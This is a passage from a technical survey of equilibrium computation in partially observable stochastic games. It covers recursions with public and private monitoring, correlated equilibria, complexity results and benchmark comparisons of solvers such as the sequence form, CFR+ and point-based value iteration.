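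A recursion that gives each belief one equilibrium must treat the two signals alike, so it can find only the equilibria in the first two rows. The game has equilibria based on the belief, but they are worse for both players. The recursion on policy trees avoids choosing one equilibrium for each belief by passing back whole sets of plans, although the order in which it deletes plans can affect which equilibria remain.

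### Passing back a set of values

Instead of choosing a single value, one can pass back all of them. Let $E_t(B)$ be the set of equilibrium payoff vectors with $t$ stages to go, and let $E_0$ contain only zero. A vector $v$ belongs to $E_{t+1}(B)$ if there are decision rules $\gamma$ and a promised payoff vector $w(z)$ for every public signal $z$ such that:

- each promise $w(z)$ belongs to $E_t$ at the belief that follows $z$;
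- $\gamma$ is an equilibrium of the one-stage game in which player $i$ earns $R_i(s, a) + w_i(z)$, and $v$ is its payoff vector.

*Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1990) develops this idea for infinitely repeated games with discounted payoffs. These games have no last stage to start from, so the paper uses self-generating sets, in which every payoff can be supported by promises of future payoffs from the same set. It also gives an iterative procedure for computing the set of equilibrium payoffs. A finite game needs only the structure of this argument, with the recursion starting from the last stage.

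In the example, the set has three elements with one stage to go and 13 with two, ranging from 1.75 to 5.8. These counts cover only strategies that respond to the public signal and not to a player's own past action. The set grows because the players can combine the promises in different ways.

If the players also see a public coin toss, they can promise an average of the payoffs from going north and going south. Suppose they go south after a bad signal with probability 3/4 and otherwise go north. A bad signal is then worth 1.5 on average, so working earns 5.85 and shirking 5.8. They still work, and the milder punishment raises their payoff from 5.8 to 5.85.

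The recursion and the coin toss both work only if the players know which promise applies, and the players do know if they all see the same signal. Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, gives the example of firms that choose their outputs privately and then all see the market price, which also depends on random demand.

### Why private signals break it

Now suppose that each player sees a private signal. If both worked, each signal is good with probability 0.9, independently of the other. Player 1 plans to punish a bad signal by going south. But after seeing one, player 1 still believes with probability 0.9 that player 2 saw a good signal and will go north. Going north is worth 2.7 to player 1 and going south 0.1, so player 1 does not carry out the punishment.

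With independent signals, no equilibrium has both players work for certain. If they did, each player's signal would reveal nothing about the other's, so their second-stage choices would be independent and would have to form one of the three second-stage equilibria. A player who shirked would get at least as much in the second stage as that equilibrium gives. If the equilibrium has players go north or south with certainty, their choices do not depend on the signals. If it is the mixed equilibrium, each player gets 3/4, which is the least a best response can give. The player would therefore gain 1 in the first stage by shirking and lose nothing in the second.

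The players can work in equilibrium if their signals are correlated, for example with these probabilities:

| First stage | Both signals good | Both signals bad | Signals differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both worked | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| At least one shirked | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.04 |

After working and seeing a bad signal, player 1 believes with probability 0.8 that player 2 also saw one. Going south is then worth 0.8, and going north is worth 0.6. If both players follow their signals, working earns $3 + 2.72 = 5.72$ and shirking earns $4 + 1.32 = 5.32$.

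The players' second-stage behaviour is a correlated equilibrium of that stage, with their private signals serving as the correlating device. It is not a Nash equilibrium of the stage on its own, because their choices are correlated. *Beliefs and Private Monitoring* (Phelan and Skrzypacz, 2012) describes this as a basic difficulty of repeated games with private signals, and cites Michihiro Kandori's observation that the correlating device becomes more complex over time. The games in that paper have no last stage, but the device also becomes more complex in a finite game, because each new stage adds a private action and observation to every player's history.

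With private signals, the set-valued recursion therefore can't index the possible continuation payoffs by what everyone knows, as it can with public signals. The payoffs depend instead on the joint distribution of the private histories, which results from the earlier decision rules. A player who shirks secretly also knows that this distribution has changed, while the other player does not.

### What can still be done with private signals

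Phelan and Skrzypacz restrict attention to strategies with a fixed number of memory states. To predict the other players, a player needs only a belief about their current memory states, and the size of this belief does not grow over time. For each of the player's own memory states, Phelan and Skrzypacz compute the set of beliefs the player might hold there. They need to check for profitable deviations only at the extreme points of each set, because the gain from a deviation is linear in the belief. The method tests whether a given strategy profile is an equilibrium, but it does not produce the full set of equilibrium payoffs.

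*Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* instead requires each player's actions to be optimal whatever the others have seen. This makes beliefs irrelevant, and a variant of Abreu and colleagues' recursion works when the players share a public randomising device. The requirement is very restrictive near the end of a finite game. In the example, it leaves only the three second-stage equilibria, played regardless of the signals, so both players shirk.

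*Dynamic Games With Hidden Actions and Hidden States* (Cole and Kocherlakota, 1998) extends the recursion to games in which each player takes hidden actions that can influence a hidden state. Their algorithm finds the sequential equilibria in which players use their private information only through the state they privately observe. This restriction keeps the problem from growing with the length of the private history.

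It suits games in which a player's current state and the public information together determine that player's beliefs about the others. If the example with correlated signals continued for another stage, an old signal would still help a player guess what the other had seen, so the player would have a reason to remember it.

*Recursive structure and equilibria in games with private monitoring*, however, argues that these games do have a recursive structure, since one can represent them as a sequence of one-stage games with incomplete information. This need not conflict with Kandori's observation. The private information relevant to a player in each one-stage game may grow with the history, so a recursion can exist and still be large. The planner's recursion on occupancy states has the same drawback in zero-sum games.

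### Correlated equilibria with shared information

Private histories correlate the players' behaviour as a side effect. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, instead let the players use shared random seeds, and look for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by switching to another action after seeing the recommended one. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player gains by deciding to ignore the recommendations before seeing any of them. Every correlated equilibrium is also a coarse one.

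Definitions of correlated equilibrium also differ in when players receive their recommendations. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) distinguishes a mediator who gives each player a whole strategy at the start from one who reveals each action only when the player needs it. Aumann's definition, applied to policy trees, has the mediator recommend a whole strategy at the start, whereas Liu and Zhang's recommendations arrive one stage at a time.

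Under the plan in which the players go north after a quarter of bad signals, both players work if the mediator tosses the coin only after the signal. If the mediator instead hands out complete plans at the start, a player told to go north after either signal knows that shirking carries no punishment. Shirking then earns that player 7, and working earns 6. A shared seed that the players could read in advance would cause the same problem.

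A mediator of the second kind can therefore support more plans, and algorithms usually aim to meet only this weaker requirement. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (2026) notes that even when every player sees the state, existing algorithms mostly compute relaxed versions of the equilibrium with complete plans.

Liu and Zhang's recursion works backwards over every possible value of the common information and, at each value, solves a one-stage game in which the players choose decision rules. A table of all pure rules would have $|A_i|^{P_i}$ entries for a player with $P_i$ possible pieces of private information. Liu and Zhang avoid this table because the payoffs are linear in each player's rule, which consists of only $|A_i| P_i$ probabilities. Correlation helps because a correlated equilibrium of a one-stage game in table form can be found by linear programming. Garrido-Merchán notes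 that no comparably efficient method is known for Nash equilibria with general payoffs.

They prove that the recursion gives an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium for zero-sum games and teams, and an $\varepsilon$-correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium for other games. Like Nayyar and colleagues' recursion, the proof assumes that beliefs don't depend on strategies, and it covers the same kinds of information sharing, such as full sharing, a one-stage delay, and longer delays when nobody's actions affect the state. For teams, the equilibrium may be worse than the best joint strategy, because finding that strategy requires the harder joint maximisation.

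The common information grows with every stage, so Liu and Zhang also shorten it. They keep only the last $L$ stages and compute the belief as if the state had been uniformly distributed before then. This works if the players' joint observations are informative enough, meaning that for some $\gamma > 0$, any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$ about the state lead to observation probabilities that differ by at least $\gamma \|b - b'\|_1$. The sounds in the tiger problem meet this condition with $\gamma = 0.7$ while the players listen, since a report that is right with probability 0.85 is equivalent to the truth with probability 0.7 and a coin toss otherwise.

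New observations then gradually correct the wrong starting belief, and a window whose length grows with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$ is enough. Suppose that using the shortened information causes average errors of at most $\varepsilon_r$ in rewards and $\varepsilon_z$ in the probabilities of new common information, and that the solver finds each one-stage equilibrium to within $\varepsilon_e$. With $T$ stages, no player can gain more than $2T\varepsilon_r + T^2\varepsilon_z + T\varepsilon_e$ by deviating. Bounding the average error is enough because an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium allows large mistakes at unlikely histories. Liu and Zhang also give a version that learns the game's probabilities from repeated play.

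This does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the example, the recursion could return north after a good signal and south after a bad one, since it treats the two signals separately. But it solves the second stage independently of the first, and a solver that selects higher payoffs will return north after both signals. The players then shirk and get 4 instead of 5.8.

Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, shorten both the private and the common information. They show that every Nash equilibrium of the shortened game is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the original, and that $\varepsilon$ tends to zero as the window of retained information gets longer. They assume that the influence of old information fades, rather than that each observation is informative.

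The game they study has no last stage, and one still has to find a Nash equilibrium of the shortened game, which is difficult with general payoffs. They also keep the assumption that beliefs do not depend on strategies, so their theorem does not cover games like Alice and Bob's, in which one player's action reveals something about what that player knows.

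## What each method costs

The sequence form solves a finite-horizon zero-sum POSG with a single linear program. The planner's recursion solves the same game stage by stage, but the distribution it works on can be almost as large as the whole game tree. Which method takes less work depends on the game and its number of stages. Complexity theory covers the worst case, and researchers have timed solvers against one another on small games.

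### Tables or tree

Complexity results describe how running time grows with the size of the input, and the input for a POSG can be either the tables that define it or the complete game tree. The zero-sum version of the broadcast channel has four states, and each player has two actions and two observations, so its tables contain 256 transition probabilities and 16 rewards. With ten stages, its sequence form can have 293 billion payoff coefficients.

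Solving the linear program for the sequence form takes time polynomial in the size of the tree, but the tree grows 16-fold with each extra stage, so the time is exponential in the horizon. A computer 16 times as fast could handle at most about one more stage in the same time.

The problem is hard even for one player when the tables are the input. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete if the horizon is at most the number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class.

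When two teammates cannot pool their information, deciding whether they have a joint strategy worth at least a given amount is NEXP-complete, again with a horizon of at most the number of states. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) proved this in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Here the proposed solution is a joint strategy, which lists an action for each of exponentially many private histories.

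The proof that the problem is as hard as any in NEXP uses a game in which chance gives each player the coordinates of a square in a huge grid, one binary digit at a time. Each player must then name a tile for that square. The team gets the required reward only if the players always name the same tile for the same square and compatible tiles for neighbouring squares. A successful joint strategy is therefore a valid tiling of the whole grid, and the number of squares is exponential in the number of digits. The problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, and this conclusion doesn't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

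Judy Goldsmith and Martin Mundhenk showed in *Competition Adds Complexity* (2007) that the problem is harder still when two such teams oppose each other. Deciding whether one team has a strategy that earns a positive reward against every reply is complete for NEXP with an NP oracle, a hypothetical device that answers any question in NP in one step. It is harder because finding the opposing team's best reply is itself a team problem.

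The sequence form solves a two-player zero-sum game in time exponential in the size of the tables, whereas a team problem probably needs more than exponential time in the worst case. Each player's problem in the zero-sum game is a linear program. A team has to maximise a product of both players' weights, which can have several local maxima, as it did in the team version of Alice and Bob's game.

With general payoffs, finding a Nash equilibrium is hard even when the input is the whole tree. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that it is PPAD-complete, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng then proved this for two players. Every problem in PPAD has a solution, but the proof that one exists follows a path through an exponentially large graph. Most researchers believe that PPAD-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. These results cover games with one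 stage and no hidden state, so the difficulty does not come from private histories.

| Problem | Input is the tree | Input is the tables, with a short horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One player | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Two players, zero-sum | Polynomial time | Exponential time |
| A team of two | NP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Two players with general payoffs, any one equilibrium | PPAD-complete | At least as hard as PPAD |

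### Games without a last stage

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP with an infinite horizon, whether some strategy earns more than a given amount. This holds even if later rewards count for less. The same is true of POSGs, because they include POMDPs as a special case.

Discounted rewards still allow approximation. Suppose that rewards lie between $-r$ and $r$, and that each stage counts $\delta < 1$ times as much as the one before. All the stages after the first $T$ are then worth between $-\delta^T r/(1-\delta)$ and $\delta^T r/(1-\delta)$ to a player. If the players use an equilibrium of the $T$-stage game and do anything at all afterwards, no player can gain more than

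$$\frac{2\,\delta^T r}{1-\delta}$$

by deviating. This doesn't contradict the undecidability result. If the best achievable amount is exactly equal to the threshold, longer horizons give ever closer estimates but never settle the question.

With $\delta = 0.9$ and $r = 1$, a guarantee of 0.1 requires 51 stages. Delage and colleagues prove a similar bound on how deep their heuristic search must go in a discounted game, which gives about the same depth here. A 51-stage tree for the broadcast channel could have more than $10^{60}$ pairs of histories at the end. At ten stages the guarantee is about 7, which is weak when total payoffs lie between −10 and 10.

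Sang and Maheshwari cut the players' memory instead of the horizon. In their truncated game, players remember only the last $\ell$ pieces of common and private information, which leads to an error of at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2r}{(1-\delta)^2}\Big[4f(\ell) + 4\delta\, g(\ell) + \max_i f_i(\ell)\Big].$$

Here $f$ bounds the error that forgetting causes in the common-information belief, $g$ bounds the error in predicting new common information, and $f_i$ bounds the error in player $i$'s private belief.

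Their example has a hidden state that only one player's actions influence, a noisy public signal of that state, and private information that is redrawn at random at each stage. Here $g = 0$ and $f = f_i = \alpha^\ell$, where $\alpha$ is the product of how much the current state affects the probabilities of the next one and the largest ratio between the probabilities of the same signal in two different states. If the first factor is 1/4 and the signal is right with probability 2/3, then the second is 2 and $\alpha = 1/2$. With $\delta = 0.9$ and $r = 1$, a window of 14 stages brings $\varepsilon$ below 0.1.

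A 14-stage window is much shorter than 51 stages, but the truncated game is still large. With four possible public events per stage, it has $4^{14}$, or about 268 million, states. If each player's private information takes two values per stage, a decision rule must cover 16,384 private windows. The method also needs a hidden state that keeps changing. If the tiger stays put while the players listen, $\alpha$ is greater than 1 and the bound no longer shrinks. Cutting the horizon needs no such condition, and it also works when beliefs depend on strategies, a case Sang and Maheshwari exclude.

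### Up to four stages, the linear program wins

The comparisons below all use two-player zero-sum games, and most use the same five. Two are competitive versions of the tiger problem. The others are the broadcast channel, a game in which two robots collect cans and have to recharge, and a repeated matching game that pays player 1 two units for two heads. Each of the five has two to four states, and each player has two to four actions and at most three observations. The broadcast channel and robot games were originally team problems, and researchers made them zero-sum by having player 2 minimise the reward.

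Delage and colleagues compared their heuristic search with the sequence-form program and with CFR+, a faster version of counterfactual regret minimisation in which regret totals never fall below zero. They gave each program one hour on a laptop. The table gives the time each program needed to finish. The sequence-form program finished when it found an exact solution. The other two finished when the gap between what their two computed strategies guarantee was at most 1% of the largest possible range of payoffs. Where a program missed this target, the table gives the gap after an hour.

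| Game | Stages | Sequence form | CFR+ | Heuristic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channel | 3 | 1 s | 1 min | 27 s |
| Broadcast channel | 4 | 3 s | 47 min | 4.4% |
| Adversarial tiger | 4 | 8 s | 13 min | 2.6% |
| Recycling robots | 4 | 13 s | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Recycling robots | 5 | No result | No result | 10.7% |
| Competitive tiger | 3 | 48 s | 30 min | 3.8% |
| Competitive tiger | 4 | 14 min | No result | 4.8% |
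| Competitive tiger | 5 | No result | No result | 53.3% |

The sequence form was at least as fast as the other methods wherever it finished, but it failed abruptly as the horizon grew. In the competitive tiger problem, each player has four actions and three observations, so adding one stage can raise the number of payoff coefficients from 48 million to 6.9 billion. Heuristic search still returned strategies at that horizon, but with a gap of 53%, which is too wide to be useful. The gap is based on the program's own bounds because computing the best responses took too long.

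Heuristic search did better than two earlier heuristic programs by Auke Wiggers. On the smallest games, it also reached very low exploitability sooner than CFR+. At longer horizons, CFR+ did better as long as a full pass through the tree was still feasible.

### Five to ten stages

Escudie and colleagues (2024) tested point-based value iteration, which updates values at a sample of occupancy states. With a two-hour limit, it produced values for all five games at ten stages. CFR+ had 90 gigabytes of memory but ran out at four to seven stages in every game except the matching game. Heuristic search usually ended with very wide bounds.

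The 2024 comparison gives values but no exploitability, so it doesn't show whether each method solved the game, and some runs hit the time limit. On the competitive tiger problem, CFR+ computed a value of 0 for two and three stages, and the bounds from heuristic search were symmetric around 0. If the value is also 0 for ten stages, the three versions of the point-based algorithm were wrong by about 0.2.

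The algorithm's error bound does not explain its good results either. If $c$ is the largest absolute reward and $d$ is the distance from the sample to the farthest occupancy state, the bound for $T$ stages without discounting is $cd\,T(T+1)$. At ten stages this is $110cd$, but two payoffs can never differ by more than $20c$, so the bound is informative only if $d$ is below about 0.18. With two actions per player, there are $4^9 = 262{,}144$ sequences of joint actions before stage 10. If the players fix different sequences in advance, the resulting occupancy states share no histories and are at distance 2 from each other. No sample point can be within 0.18 of two of them, so the sample would need at least 262,144 points for that stage alone.

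The same paper also compares running times with and without private information. When both players could see the state, the point-based program solved each of the five games for 1,000 stages in at most four seconds. With private information, it did not finish some of them at ten stages. Two games with more states, actions and observations were harder still, and one of them took 40 hours for three stages, far over the stated limit.

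### Longer horizons

Conservative policy iteration, the 2026 algorithm of Escudie and colleagues, has smaller updates than the point-based algorithm. For a stage with 64 private histories, the point-based algorithm needed about 51,000 constraints with ten stored strategies, and it keeps adding strategies as its sample grows. Conservative policy iteration needs about 5,100 because it stores only the current strategy's functions.

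The table lists running time and then estimated exploitability in units of reward. The times have no stated unit, so only their ratios are informative.

| Game | Stages | Conservative policy iteration | Point-based value iteration | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channel | 3 | 11; 0 | 24; 0 | 12; 0 |
| Broadcast channel | 10 | 100; 0.01 | 637; 0.01 | 380; 0.02 |
| Broadcast channel | 100 | 1,920; 0.03 | Out of time | 10,042; 0.2 |
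| Recycling robots | 3 | 17; 0.01 | 78; 0 | 75; 0.01 |
| Recycling robots | 10 | 505; 0.07 | 3,232; 0.06 | 1,249; 0.15 |
| Recycling robots | 100 | 4,180; 0.68 | Out of time | 13,087; 2 |
| Adversarial tiger | 3 | 0.2; 0 | 0.3; 0 | 5; 0 |
| Adversarial tiger | 10 | 824; 0.24 | 956; 0.18 | 3,901; 0.3 |

Heuristic search ran out of time on all three of these games with four or more stages. At 100 stages, conservative policy iteration was the fastest, and its strategies were the least exploitable. At ten stages, the point-based algorithm found slightly better strategies for the robots and the tiger but took longer. Accuracy falls as the games get longer. An exploitability of 0.68 for the robots is about 14% of the value of 4.9 that the program found.

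Escudie and colleagues approximate exploitability differently for each program. Conservative policy iteration computes it from the values it already maintains, while CFR+ needs a separate calculation that becomes noisier as the horizon grows. The running times in the table include that calculation. Without it, CFR+ took 556 on the ten-stage tiger problem, compared with 824 for conservative policy iteration, though its strategy was still worse. The times also vary in ways that the horizon doesn't explain. For example, conservative policy iteration took 92 for ten stages of the matching game and 15 for 25 stages.

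The most serious gap is that neither paper by Escudie and colleagues includes a sequence-form program, which won the earlier comparison at short horizons.

### How much of the saving comes from merging histories

A tree for 100 stages of the broadcast channel would be far too large for any computer. The programs reach 100 stages by merging private histories that lead to the same beliefs and discarding other information they do not need. Without any of this pruning, conservative policy iteration took 2,176 instead of 29 on five stages of the broadcast channel, and 5,146 instead of 213 on the robots. Escudie and colleagues report no unpruned runs beyond five stages.

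The matching game is an extreme case because the players learn nothing during play. It is therefore optimal for each to choose heads with probability 2/5 at every stage, whatever happened before. This earns player 1 an average of 0.2 per stage. Conservative policy iteration found the correct value of 10 for 50 stages, but each player faces the same problem at stage 50 as at stage 1. This result is therefore little evidence of how the method would do in games where old observations still matter.

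Merging also helps methods that don't use a recursion on values. In the 2024 experiments, CFR+ ran out of memory on the robots at five stages. The 2026 version works on merged histories and completed 100 stages. Most of that improvement probably comes from merging, since both versions learn in the same way. A useful next test would be a linear program that merges histories wherever this is safe for every strategy. Without it, the experiments cannot show how much of the savings comes from the recursion and how much from merging.

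### Stopping early with learned values

Depth-limited solving avoids most of the tree by using estimated values below some stage. Kovařík and colleagues tested their value network in three very different games. The resulting strategies had low exploitability when the network's values were close to optimal and not otherwise. The choice of loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, made little difference.

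The saving depends on how much the players know in common. For each public state, the network needs one probability for every private history of each player. In Texas hold'em, a player can hold 1,326 different hands, so the network needs 2,652 probabilities for two players, compared with about 1.6 million possible pairs of hands. In a game with two actions, two private observations and no public events, all the histories at a stage can belong to one public state. At stage 10, the input would then have 262,144 numbers for each player. Producing the training examples also requires solving many situations in advance, and the running time during play does not include this work.
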